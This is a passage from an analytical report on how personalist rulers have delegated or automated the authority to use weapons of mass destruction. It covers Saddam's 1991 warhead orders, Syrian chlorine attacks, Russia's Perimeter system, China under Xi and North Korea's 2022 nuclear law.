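*Captured Documents* (Washington Institute, 2010) presents three researchers' findings from the Iraqi regime's records and recordings of Saddam's meetings, which became available to researchers after the American invasion of 2003. The Special Republican Guard protected Saddam from threats inside Iraq, including his own army. Kevin Woods, a retired American colonel, said Iraqi generals gave three reasons why Saddam picked its commanders: "nepotism, stupidity, and cowardice". Informers in every unit of the armed forces reported to Saddam. The historian Amatzia Baram thought Saddam sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons partly to show his officers who was in charge.

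Saddam also feared the United States. David Palkki, who worked on the captured records, said Saddam had believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him. Saddam thought the Americans might use nuclear weapons in the conflict over Kuwait even if he held back his chemical weapons, so his government rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad and dispersed the Republican Guard, its best troops. McMahon's model implies that a ruler's fears of a coup and of a foreign enemy should seldom peak together, but Saddam seems to have planned for both at once.

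### What would have triggered a launch

For four years after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq denied ever having put biological agents into weapons. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, the son-in-law who had run Saddam's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraqi officials hurried to confess before he did. They told United Nations inspectors that they had sent 25 biological missile warheads to four sites in early January 1991 and left them there throughout the war. Thirteen held botulinum toxin, ten held anthrax and two held aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer. Iraq had also deployed 50 nerve-agent warheads by August 1990, according to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. All these warheads fitted the al-Husayn, a missile with a range of about 650 kilometres, enough to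 reach Israel.

Iraqi officials also described the launch orders, but the accounts differ. The inspectors published one version in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Their chairman, Rolf Ekéus, described an Iraqi document from 1990 in an interview with Clawson and Pipes, *Dismantling Saddam's Arsenal* (1996). His deputy, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate another version, which he had heard from Iraqi ministers in September 1995 (*Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs in Iraq*, 2002). Kamil gave a fuller account, which Baram published and *Command and Control of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Arsenal* (Al-Marashi, 2003) quotes. *Iraq's Use of CW in Gulf War* (1997) includes reports about troops at the front.

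| Source | What would trigger use | Who could then fire |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | A nuclear attack on Baghdad | Not stated |
| Clawson and Pipes, interviewing Ekéus | The destruction of Baghdad by weapons of mass destruction | Local commanders |
| Duelfer | An American advance on Baghdad | Not stated |
| Al-Marashi, quoting Kamil | Lost contact with Saddam, and a belief that a nuclear attack on Baghdad was the cause | Officers of Saddam's security service |
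| *Iraq's Use of CW in Gulf War* | The start of the coalition's ground offensive | Front-line commanders |

The best-supported trigger is a nuclear attack on Baghdad, named both by officials who still served Saddam and by the son-in-law who had betrayed him. MERIP's *Nuclear Counterproliferation in the Middle East* (1995) says the targets after such an attack included enemy capitals as well as troops.

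Duelfer's version is much looser, because the Americans could have advanced on Baghdad without using nuclear weapons. Both versions probably come from the same visit. The inspectors cited what Iraq had told their chairman and deputy chairman, and Duelfer, the deputy, was in Baghdad from 17 to 20 September 1995. The inspectors finished their report within a month, while Duelfer testified more than six years later, so the nuclear condition deserves more weight.

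But Iraqi officials had a motive for stressing that condition. It made the weapons look like a last resort, and Iraq wanted the United Nations to lift sanctions. Ekéus remarked that the Iraqis liked to point him to the 1990 document. He also knew of plans for a "thunder strike", a surprise attack that he assumed only the top leaders could order. Other papers suggested that Iraq had deployed its chemical weapons in a way that suited a surprise attack, so the inspectors did not accept the advance orders as proof that Iraq meant only to retaliate. They never obtained the defence ministry's records of military missions, which might have contained the orders themselves.

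The evidence about front-line troops is weaker. A British signals officer monitoring Iraqi communications reported hearing an order that released chemical weapons for use if coalition forces crossed the border. *Newsweek* reported a similar order, citing American intelligence sources. According to the US Department of Defense's *Scuds and Chemical and Biological Weapons*, American agencies received a report on 27 January 1991 that Saddam had ordered chemical attacks to begin, but none came. Perhaps nobody gave such an order. If somebody did, Iraqi commanders either could not or would not carry it out.

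### Who held the warheads

Only Kamil's account describes how a launch would have worked. Saddam had created the Special Security Organization in 1982, after an assassination attempt, to supply his bodyguards. Most of its roughly 5,000 members came from his home town of Tikrit. Some of its units kept the chemical and biological warheads deep in the western desert, while the regular missile force had the missiles. If the security officers lost contact with Saddam and believed a nuclear attack on Baghdad was the reason, they were to fit their warheads to the regular force's missiles and fire them at Israel.

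Saddam gave this job to a security service partly because he feared a coup, according to Al-Marashi, who cites a chapter by Timothy McCarthy and Jonathan Tucker in *Planning the Unthinkable*. On Kamil's account, Saddam delegated the weapons in a way that guarded against one. The security officers held the warheads but had no means of firing them, and the missile crews had only conventional explosives. Anyone who wanted to misuse the weapons would have needed accomplices in both organisations.

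This protection against plotters would have made retaliation harder. After a nuclear attack, men from two separate organisations would have had to find each other in the desert, probably with their communications down, and assemble the weapons together. Some of the nerve-agent warheads held only one of the two chemicals that make the agent, so crews also had to add the other from jerry cans before launch. Duelfer adds that the warheads had impact fuses, which would have greatly limited their effect.

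The sources conflict on how strict the division was. Al-Marashi also writes, citing someone else, that the Special Security Organization controlled the Scud missiles during the war. If so, one organisation had nearly everything it needed, and Saddam trusted it more than Kamil's account implies. Kamil's account also reaches Al-Marashi at third hand.

Kamil's career shows the risk of relying on relatives. Saddam had put Kamil, his son-in-law, in charge of his most secret weapons, but Kamil defected to Jordan in 1995 and discussed what he knew with Ekéus.

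### Decisions Saddam kept for himself

The advance orders applied only if Saddam was dead or out of reach. Until then, he seems to have kept the decision to himself. Palkki found that in January 1991 Kamil told Saddam all the chemical and biological weapons were ready. The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* quotes a captured discussion in which Saddam approved putting chemical warheads on Scuds "only in case we are obliged and there is a great necessity". All the Scuds Iraq fired in the war carried conventional explosives.

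American warnings probably contributed to Saddam's restraint. Kamil later told *Time*, as quoted by MERIP, that if Iraq used unconventional weapons, the major powers would respond with nuclear ones and "Iraq will be exterminated". Palkki thought this threat could not fully explain Saddam's decision, since Saddam expected that a nuclear attack might come anyway. The advance orders covered an American nuclear attack that had already happened, the one situation in which the threat could no longer deter him.

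In March 1991, after the war, Saddam's forces used nerve agent against a Shia uprising around Najaf and Karbala. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *The Quartet*, his cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid and his deputy Izzat Ibrahim held commands in the area, and Kamil did much of the practical organising. The investigators warned that their detainees tended to blame people who had died or fled, so the report may exaggerate the role of Kamil, who had been dead for years when they were questioned. But all three men came from Saddam's family or innermost circle.

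The Iraq Survey Group judged that Saddam came to believe that deploying chemical weapons and delegating the authority to use them had helped keep the Americans out of Baghdad. He may have been wrong, since Iraq did not describe the orders to inspectors until 1995. American intelligence expected chemical attacks, and the CIA considered them "virtually certain" if an allied offensive pushed Iraqi forces back. That expectation may have frightened Washington regardless of what Saddam had told his missile units. But a ruler deciding whether to delegate again would be influenced more by his belief that it had worked than by whether it actually had.

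Outsiders expected Saddam to repeat the arrangement in 2003. As American troops approached Baghdad, the Pentagon said that Republican Guard units had authority to use chemical weapons if the invaders crossed a line around the city. Al-Marashi, writing that week, thought the order would probably come from the Special Security Organization, which Saddam's son Qusay now ran. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam's plan for the defence of Baghdad did include a "red line", but the investigators found no sign that crossing it was ever meant to trigger the use of chemical weapons. Anyone who infers Kim Jong Un's launch rules from his doctrine and his fears could make the same mistake.

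### Chlorine and sarin in Syria

Syria provides far more cases than Iraq, but they involve a living ruler fighting a civil war. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) identified 336 chemical attacks between 2012 and 2018 and attributed about 98 per cent to Assad's government. Their institute, GPPi, had raised the count to 349 by May 2020.

About nine in ten of the attacks used chlorine, which is easy to buy because water treatment plants need it. For the later air attacks, engineers fitted industrial gas canisters with tail fins and small wheels so crews could roll them out of the back of a transport helicopter. The same units dropped conventional barrel bombs from the same helicopters. By July 2018 only 10 to 15 of Syria's 51 helicopters of this type still worked, which made it easier for the researchers to match the helicopters' movements to attacks. They linked the bombing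 most closely to the Tiger Forces, an elite formation under Suheil al-Hassan, an Air Force Intelligence officer. More than 40 governments have accused Hassan and his associates of coordinating the first chlorine campaigns.

This evidence shows more clearly who carried out the attacks than who approved each one. However, the choice of targets in the spring of 2015 suggests direction from above. Rebels overran most of Idlib province that spring, and Schneider and Lütkefend counted 58 government chlorine attacks during the offensive. Only three hit places the two sides were fighting over. Many of the others hit towns well behind rebel lines, including remote mountain villages the army had no prospect of taking. A local commander losing a battle would presumably have wanted those helicopters at the front. Assad's military seems to have followed a general policy of punishing civilians in rebel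 areas, though local commanders may well have chosen the town or the night.

In April 2020 a team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban, blamed Syria for three chemical attacks in 2017. The team concluded that strategic attacks like these happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*. It described the commander-in-chief as the lead decision maker but did not name Assad. The team inferred this from how command in Syria worked, which is weaker evidence than a signed order.

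Branch 450, a security unit within the state weapons research centre, guarded, transported and deployed Syria's purpose-made chemical weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin, according to the Middle East Forum's *Syria's Clandestine Chemical Arsenal*, which draws on its own informants. Saddam's Special Security Organization had a similar role, but no source here describes Branch 450 as having permission to act if Assad died. Assad had less need of such an arrangement because his planners treated chemical weapons as battlefield tools, according to SWP's *Beyond Obama's Red Lines* (2019), a German study of the Syrian army. Foreign intelligence agencies had thought he was saving them for a last resort.

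Syria therefore offers little evidence about advance orders. It does suggest that rulers guard some weapons more closely than others. Assad could leave chlorine to ordinary helicopter crews because anyone could obtain it and it was far less lethal than sarin. By the researchers' count, chlorine injured more than 5,000 people and killed 188 directly. A general who wanted to overthrow Assad would have had little use for chlorine.

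### Would a machine have served Saddam better?

Saddam's arrangement, as Kamil described it, served much the same purpose as a machine that releases launch authority, and its two conditions resembled those reported for the Soviet Perimeter system. But Saddam's security officers had to judge for themselves, from a desert hundreds of kilometres away, whether Baghdad had been destroyed. If bombing had only cut their communications, they might have launched by mistake.

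Instruments that detect nuclear explosions could have done that part of the job more reliably. They would have been much less useful under Duelfer's version of the orders, because deciding when an army has "moved on Baghdad" takes judgement. A machine also could not have carried out the launch, since people had to bring the warheads to the missiles, fit them and in some cases mix the chemicals. At most, automation could have given Saddam's men a better signal of when to act.

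Saddam's choice of men also weakens the case for a machine. He feared his army, so he turned to a smaller organisation that owed its position to him, and gave it only half of what it needed. A ruler with a similar security service might feel no need for anything more elaborate. Still, nobody knows whether the officers he chose would have fired once he was dead. Most came from his home town and could expect little mercy from his enemies, which might equally have made them keener on revenge or eager to bargain with their warheads.

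Saddam's willingness to delegate chemical and biological weapons probably overstates how freely he would have delegated nuclear ones. Iraq used more than 100,000 chemical munitions during its war with Iran in the 1980s, so its officers had experience handling them. An unauthorised chemical missile would also have been far less destructive than a nuclear one, so a ruler could more easily accept the risk of handing one over. But the missile warheads were not ordinary battlefield weapons, and if Saddam believed that firing them could bring nuclear destruction on Iraq, he was trusting his officers with something close to a nuclear decision.

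Saddam's army had already begun to think about nuclear war. An Iraqi manual on the subject would have allowed brigades to have nuclear weapons only in exceptional cases, such as when they were fighting alone on a distant front. But according to the Washington Institute, the manual also argued that lower commanders needed to be able to fire on their own authority because a battle could change quickly. Saddam had strong reasons to refuse them that authority, but he never had to decide, because Iraq had not finished a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War wrecked the programme.

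## What have the Soviet Union, Russia and China chosen?

Saddam Hussein left his security officers to judge whether a nuclear attack had destroyed Baghdad. Soviet engineers automated part of that judgement with a system called Perimeter, which could detect nuclear explosions, determine that communications from Moscow had stopped and transmit a launch order to the surviving missiles. Former officials disagreed about whether a person still had to approve the launch.

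Perimeter is the best-documented dead hand system, but it is weak evidence about personalist rulers because the Soviet party leadership ordered it. Vladimir Putin, who holds much more personal power than those leaders did, inherited the system, and his military has modernised a bunker that supports it. Xi Jinping has no known equivalent and is instead preparing his forces to launch faster.

### How Perimeter works

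Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, explains that from the early 1970s the Soviet Union planned mainly to absorb an American attack and then retaliate. Its launch orders therefore had to outlive the first explosions, which meant building spare communication channels and reserve command posts. Perimeter is one of those channels. Put together from several accounts, the sequence runs roughly like this:

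1. The leadership sends a preliminary command. This does not order a launch, but it lets the command posts transmit a launch order later. Podvig thinks the leadership would normally send it once the early-warning system had detected an attack. Some former officers described a switch that the leadership would turn on earlier, during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
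3. The command posts check whether they can still reach the political leadership and the General Staff, the military's central headquarters. If they can, they wait for orders.
4. A delay gives anyone alive in Moscow time to stop the process. Former officers put it at up to an hour, while Podvig mentions a wait but gives no fixed length.
5. If no order comes, a few duty officers in a bunker may launch. An interview on Daily Kos (2009), apparently with the journalist David Hoffman, describes three or four men in a concrete globe buried outside Moscow. They had to confirm that the switch was on, that the lines to the leadership were dead, and that there was evidence of nuclear strikes.
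6. The officers fire command rockets, which broadcast the launch order as they fly over the country. The order goes straight to the missile silos and, in later versions, to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. Missiles that have survived in their silos then launch without any action by their crews.

Perimeter takes most people out of a launch, even with officers in the bunker. The Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles, have almost 6,000 officers on duty, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. The command rockets can bypass the crews at the silos and leave the choice to the few officers in the bunker. This would suit a ruler who expected his missile crews to refuse to launch after his death, if he could find three or four officers willing to do it.

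### Who would have pressed the button?

Much of the evidence about Perimeter comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which collects interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with retired Soviet officials as the Cold War ended. Four of the officials described an automatic trigger that could fire the command rockets with nobody in the bunker. A fifth witness, Valery Yarynich, spoke to the magazine *Wired*.

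| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces | The automatic trigger existed but was off except in a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev | Senior adviser in the Communist Party's defence industry department | The trigger existed, and a leader would have to release it |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff officer and adviser on nuclear strategy | The command rockets existed, but the military rejected the fully automatic version |
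| Viktor Surikov | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | His team designed the trigger, and the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
| Valery Yarynich | Retired Rocket Forces officer | Perimeter was never a traditional doomsday machine |

Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that a system then in place would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if an attack had destroyed every command centre and killed every leader. Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, and Korobushin answered that the system was not on. Kataev, who took part in that conversation, later explained that a leader would first have to unblock a central mechanism that prevented firing. Sensors beside each command rocket could then launch it.

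A trigger that is switched on only in a crisis could stay on for years if leaders felt threatened for that long. Kataev said that his department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept somebody on duty every night, but he did not claim that the trigger was on during those years.

Four days after Korobushin's interview, Danilevich gave Hines and colleagues a very different account. He confirmed that the Soviet Union had built command rockets like those of the United States, but said the military had considered and rejected a fully automatic system because it could cause an accidental nuclear war.

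Surikov's account, from September 1993, contradicts Korobushin's. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, with its seismic, light and radiation sensors. The director of his institute and Oleg Baklanov, the party official responsible for military industry, approved the idea, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the trigger "was never realized" and that Korobushin had persuaded Akhromeev to reject it.

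If Surikov was right, Korobushin helped to stop the system and later told an American that it existed. He may have wanted the United States to believe that retaliation was certain. Or he may have been thinking of the command rockets, which nearly everyone agrees were real, and described them as having a trigger they lacked. It is also possible that Surikov was wrong because he knew about his own team's design but not a later one.

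Danilevich's testimony deserves the most weight. He assisted Akhromeev on doctrine from 1984, so he was well placed to know what the marshal had refused. His interviewers also taped the conversation, whereas their record of Korobushin's interview is based on notes. Podvig cites a Soviet document that supports Danilevich on the main point. Its author complained that officials were paying too little attention to a proposal for an automatic mode, so the system cannot have been running automatically at the time.

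But Podvig also thinks that Perimeter was already technically able to run automatically in the 1980s. Korobushin may therefore have been right about the equipment and Danilevich about how the military used it. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, leave open whether the automatic trigger ever became fully operational, but note that two Western specialists, Steven Zaloga and Bruce Blair, believed it did.

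Podvig doubts that the difference matters much at that stage, since an officer deep in a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does little that a wire from the light to the key would not do. That is fair for an officer who only follows a checklist, but a person can still doubt a warning that satisfies the checklist, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. A ruler who wants certain revenge would remove the officer because the officer might doubt the warning.

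### Time to wait

Yarynich and another veteran, Zheleznyakov, told *Wired* that Perimeter was meant to keep Soviet leaders from launching too early in a crisis. Zheleznyakov said the aim was to "cool down all these hotheads", as quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, writes that an American president who has to launch before enemy missiles arrive may fail to respond to a real attack or may respond to a false warning. Soviet leaders also had little time. According to Korobushin, their satellites could see American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. He thought 14 minutes was enough even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide.

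Yarynich and Zheleznyakov had a motive to make their work sound benign, but Surikov gave their account some support while discussing something else. He said that well-informed Soviet leaders leaned towards striking first because they did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively. Two estimates justified that fear. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the Rocket Forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The Rocket Forces' research institute put the figure at 10 per cent. According to Danilevich, Soviet planners thought a tenth of the arsenal was enough to do unacceptable damage to the United States, so even the higher estimate only just met that minimum.

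A system that got the launch order to more of the surviving missiles would have made waiting less dangerous. It is harder to know whether it calmed Soviet leaders. They would have had to understand and trust it, and the same fear of a first strike also led them to fund VRYAN, the KGB program that fed their anxiety.

### Built by a committee

In *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, Hoffman writes that the Soviet leadership built Perimeter because it feared an American strike on itself, a fear he dates from Leonid Brezhnev's time as party leader. Nothing in these accounts suggests that fear of its own officers was a motive. Soviet officials did worry about unauthorised launches. Danilevich said that the military first worked on preventing them and only then on guaranteeing that an authorised launch would happen. Once it had done the work on prevention, it was willing to trust a few duty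 officers to carry out an authorised launch.

The decisions also went through committees. Podvig reproduces a chronology of the command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Between 1975 and 1980, engineers proposed a bunker with "absolute" protection. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the arms industry, ordered technical proposals in February 1981 and started construction in January 1982. The party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers backed the project in a resolution.

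Brezhnev was hardly in a position to impose a personal design. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide about nuclear weapons, and that he gave his defence minister a free hand. After a massive stroke in January 1976 he did very little, and Burr and Savranskaya report that decisions about strategic weapons passed to the missile industry. He was the first of three party leaders to die between November 1982 and March 1985. A government led by sick old men had good reason to plan for a moment when nobody at the top could respond, even if it did not fear a coup.

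The Soviet Union was not under personal rule when it developed Perimeter, which affects how far the case can be generalised. Stalin, who did rule personally, kept the first Soviet bombs out of the army's hands. His successors led a state in which a party secretary could approve an automatic trigger and a marshal could still refuse it. Baklanov, the secretary in Surikov's story, was later one of the men who went to Crimea to confront Mikhail Gorbachev during the August 1991 coup. A personalist ruler who commissioned such a machine would want to know the motives of the officials promoting it, and he might have nobody like Marshal Akhromeev to argue with them.

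### Russia under Putin

Putin fits the definition of a personalist ruler much better than Brezhnev did. Constitutional changes in 2020 allow him to stay in office until 2036. In 2016 he took a standard coup-proofing measure by creating a National Guard that reports to him and putting his former bodyguard, Viktor Zolotov, in charge. He also has reason to fear an armed revolt, because Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries marched towards Moscow in June 2023.

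But the army and the General Staff are still large professional institutions. Russia's published nuclear doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Under the system Russia inherited from the Soviet Union, the president also needed the military commanders who held the enabling codes, and in some cases, according to The Moscow Times, crews had to enter those codes at the launch site. There is no public evidence that Putin has taken the codes away from his commanders.

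Russian officials have said little about Perimeter, and mostly to boast. General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Rocket Forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy head of Putin's Security Council, warned Donald Trump on social media about the "Dead Hand", and Trump responded by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines. Viktor Yesin, a retired general, spoke more soberly in an interview translated by the blog Russian Defense Policy. He said that Perimeter works and that Russia has improved it, but that by the time it operated Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived an attack.

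In 2026, journalists made two larger claims. One was that Russia can launch its nuclear weapons without people. *Russia can launch nukes without humans*, a column published in The Hill in May, quotes a description of Perimeter as a mechanism that would launch every Soviet nuclear weapon with no command from a human being. RAND, an American research institute, describes the system more carefully as one that allows a launch without real-time commands from the national leadership. That wording fits a launch by human duty officers in a bunker.

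The other claim was that Russia had reactivated the system. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) came from a joint investigation with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center. The Danish investigative outlet had collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military ordered enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the complex inside Kosvinsky Kamen.

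The purchases are good evidence of a big upgrade but not of a reactivation. Podvig, whom the Dossier Center quoted in its story, replied that the system had never been off, so nobody could have reactivated it. The chronology he published leaves little doubt that the bunker has been operating for years, and he found nothing to suggest that the basic principles of Russian command had changed. Russian state media gave conflicting accounts. Esina (2026), in *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System*, repeated the Dossier Center's findings in the government's newspaper, while Ikodinović (2026), in *Secret Bunker, "Dead Hand" and New Russian Nuclear Weapons*, called the story untrue on the Serbian site of the state agency Sputnik.

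The best evidence that Perimeter can launch without people comes from Victor Khalin, a retired major-general who took part in work on the bunker after 2005. He wrote that the upgraded system can operate in both an "automated" mode, in which a person completes the process, and an "automatic" mode, in which nobody does. If Khalin is right, Russia could probably remove the duty officers from the last step, but Perimeter would not necessarily be ready to fire by itself on an ordinary day. Even the Soviet proposal for automatic operation would have used it only in a crisis, after somebody in authority had sent the preliminary command.

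Putin's record therefore gives little support to the idea that fear of a coup leads to automation. The heavy purchases for the bunker began five years before Wagner's mutiny, so the mutiny cannot explain them. The experts Esina quotes point to foreign threats, including the American bunker-busting bombs used against Iran. Podvig sees no sign of paranoia, since any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack. But if Putin had decided after 2023 to automate the last step, outsiders would probably not know, because procurement records list cables and cement, which an upgraded bunker needs whether or not an officer performs that step.

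### China under Xi

China traditionally kept its warheads in central storage, apart from its missiles, and relied on hiding enough of both to retaliate later. A dead hand would be of little use to such a force, because it can launch missiles by radio signal but cannot bring warheads out of mountain storage and fit them to the missiles. Soviet specialists, by contrast, installed the warhead once a missile was in its silo and then handed the armed weapon to the missile crew, according to Podvig (2025).

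China has been moving towards the Soviet arrangement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged in 2024 that China might be keeping a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime for the first time. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. A loaded silo does not prove that the missile carries a warhead, but missiles meant for quick use would eventually need warheads on them.

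The Pentagon also says China is trying to build what its military calls an early warning counterstrike, in which China would launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they exploded. New satellites and radars would supply the warning. Launching this early would protect the arsenal against a disarming attack and let Xi give the order while he is still alive. But he would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was true, which is the pressure Perimeter was supposed to relieve.

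Xi has removed many of the officers who would carry out his order to launch. In July 2023 he replaced the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, with men from the navy and the air force. The party expelled the new commander in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer on the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi commands the armed forces. This left only Xi and one other member on the commission, which had seven members in 2022.

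China's government usually attributes the dismissals of missile commanders to corruption, which may well be a large part of the truth. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence findings that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel and that some silo lids would not open properly. Such problems would give a ruler grounds to dismiss his commanders even if he did not fear a coup. But replacing them with outsiders who have no following in the force is also what a ruler worried about a coup would do.

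Xi's behaviour fits poorly with a simple version of the argument about fear. Feaver would expect a leader who distrusts his officers to keep warheads away from them, yet China seems to be bringing missiles closer to readiness while it purges the people in charge of them. Xi may believe he has frightened the force into obedience. He may also fear American missiles more than his own generals. The faulty silos suggest another difficulty, because a leader who could not trust reports about his missiles' fuel would have no better reason to trust reports about a launch machine.

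### Two promises to keep humans in control

Xi has twice discussed human control with an American president, and the two agreements cover different things. When he met Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, both leaders affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. China's official summary included the same point. This was a political statement that did not define control or provide a way to check it.

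In September 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

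| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi |
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions involving "super intelligence" |
| American record | A written White House summary | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese record | The same point in an official summary | A general line about human control of AI |
| Means of checking | None | None |

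*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the November 2026 understanding. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes the Chinese account, which called for keeping AI "always under human control" without repeating Bessent's specific point. A week after Bessent's interview, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

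The newer promise covers many more kinds of military action, but it may leave out the kind of machine a nervous ruler would be most likely to build. A rule-based launch system needs seismic sensors, radios and a fixed list of conditions, none of which is "super intelligence" in any ordinary sense. The 2024 wording covers such a system better because it concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, whatever the technology. But a ruler could still argue that he had exercised human control when he approved the rule.

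Xi gave up little by making either promise. A leader who intends to make the launch decision himself loses nothing by agreeing that a computer should not make it, and China had no known automated launch system to dismantle. Russia, which has Perimeter, took part in neither agreement. The promises fit Xi's current preference for a faster order from the top, but they are poor evidence of what he would do if he came to believe that he might not live to give that order.

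### Power inside strong institutions

Putin and Xi have gathered personal power in states that can protect a retaliatory force without depending on a dead hand. Hines asked Danilevich whether a trigger that leaders could turn on and off might at least help to defend the country. Danilevich replied that the military instead kept a reserve of mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy practically could not destroy. Launch orders could come from the General Staff or from the command centres of the rocket forces, the air force, the navy or the army, with the command rockets as a last resort. A state with these forces and command centres has much less to gain from taking the last officer out of the process, as do rulers who inherit them. Running such a system also takes many trusted professionals.

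Automation is more likely to spread in the way such a state assesses warnings. Podvig worries most about the stage when Russian officials interpret early-warning data and decide whether to send the preliminary command. In Russia the staff on duty would probably have to confirm a warning from the satellites. But if the signs of an attack passed a certain threshold, the system might send the warning to the highest levels without that confirmation, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Xi's plans for a rapid counterstrike will create a similar demand for speed. A ruler could keep the launch decision to himself and still depend on a computer for nearly all the information behind it.

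That makes the judgement of the officers between the computer and the missiles more important. Podvig recounts a case from Yarynich's book in which the command centre of the Rocket Forces sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, because the others recognised the error. Their commanders presumably expected to keep their jobs after ignoring an order from headquarters. Officers who have seen their superiors purged may find it safer to obey.

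## What do North Korea's rules say happens if Kim Jong Un is killed?

A North Korean law of September 2022 provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the system through which Kim Jong Un commands his nuclear forces. The constitution, which parliament revised in March 2026, lets him delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a command body. Neither text mentions a machine, and the wording fits a standing order to people better than a device that launches by itself. In May 2026 many news outlets conflated the two texts and wrongly reported that the constitution now orders an automatic launch.

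### The 2022 law

A 2013 law reserved the final order to use nuclear weapons for Kim as supreme commander, but a paper for the Nautilus Institute found that the government had otherwise declared nothing about how it commanded them. A much fuller law replaced it on 8 September 2022. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from the South Korean diplomatic research institute IFANS, says the new law is clearer on command, though its doctrine mostly repeats what officials had already said and done that year. NK News' *North Korea's new nuclear law drives nail in the coffin of denuclearization* describes the law's passages on command as the most detailed official statements so far.

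Lee Sangkyu, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in Seoul, explains the law's third article in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*. The first clause gives Kim command as president of state affairs, the head of state, whereas the 2013 law named him as supreme commander. Lee takes this to mean that nuclear decisions moved from the military to the national level. TASS quoted the clause's phrase "monolithic command", and Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* quoted its phrase "all decisive powers". The second clause creates a state nuclear command body. Kim appoints its members, who assist him at every stage from making a decision to carrying it out.

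Most of the argument has been about the third clause, which applies when an attack by hostile forces puts the command and control system "in danger". In that case "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", in the state news agency's translation, which The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* reprinted. The strike is to follow an "operation plan decided in advance", a phrase that Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* also quotes.

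An attack could arguably meet the condition without killing Kim, for example by cutting his telephone lines while he sat unhurt in a bunker. His death from a heart attack would not meet it. The attack doesn't have to be nuclear. Elsewhere the law permits nuclear use after "a nuclear or non-nuclear attack" on the leadership or the nuclear command, according to SpaceWar. That covers the attack Kim has most reason to expect from South Korea, which plans to hit the North's leaders with conventional missiles if the North uses nuclear weapons. In his speech on the law, Kim cited the South's Kill Chain, a related plan to strike the North's missiles before they launch.

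The first clause gives Kim every decisive power, yet under the third a strike happens automatically. Both can hold if he made the decision in advance by approving the plan. But the sentence doesn't specify who would carry out the strike.

### Article 89

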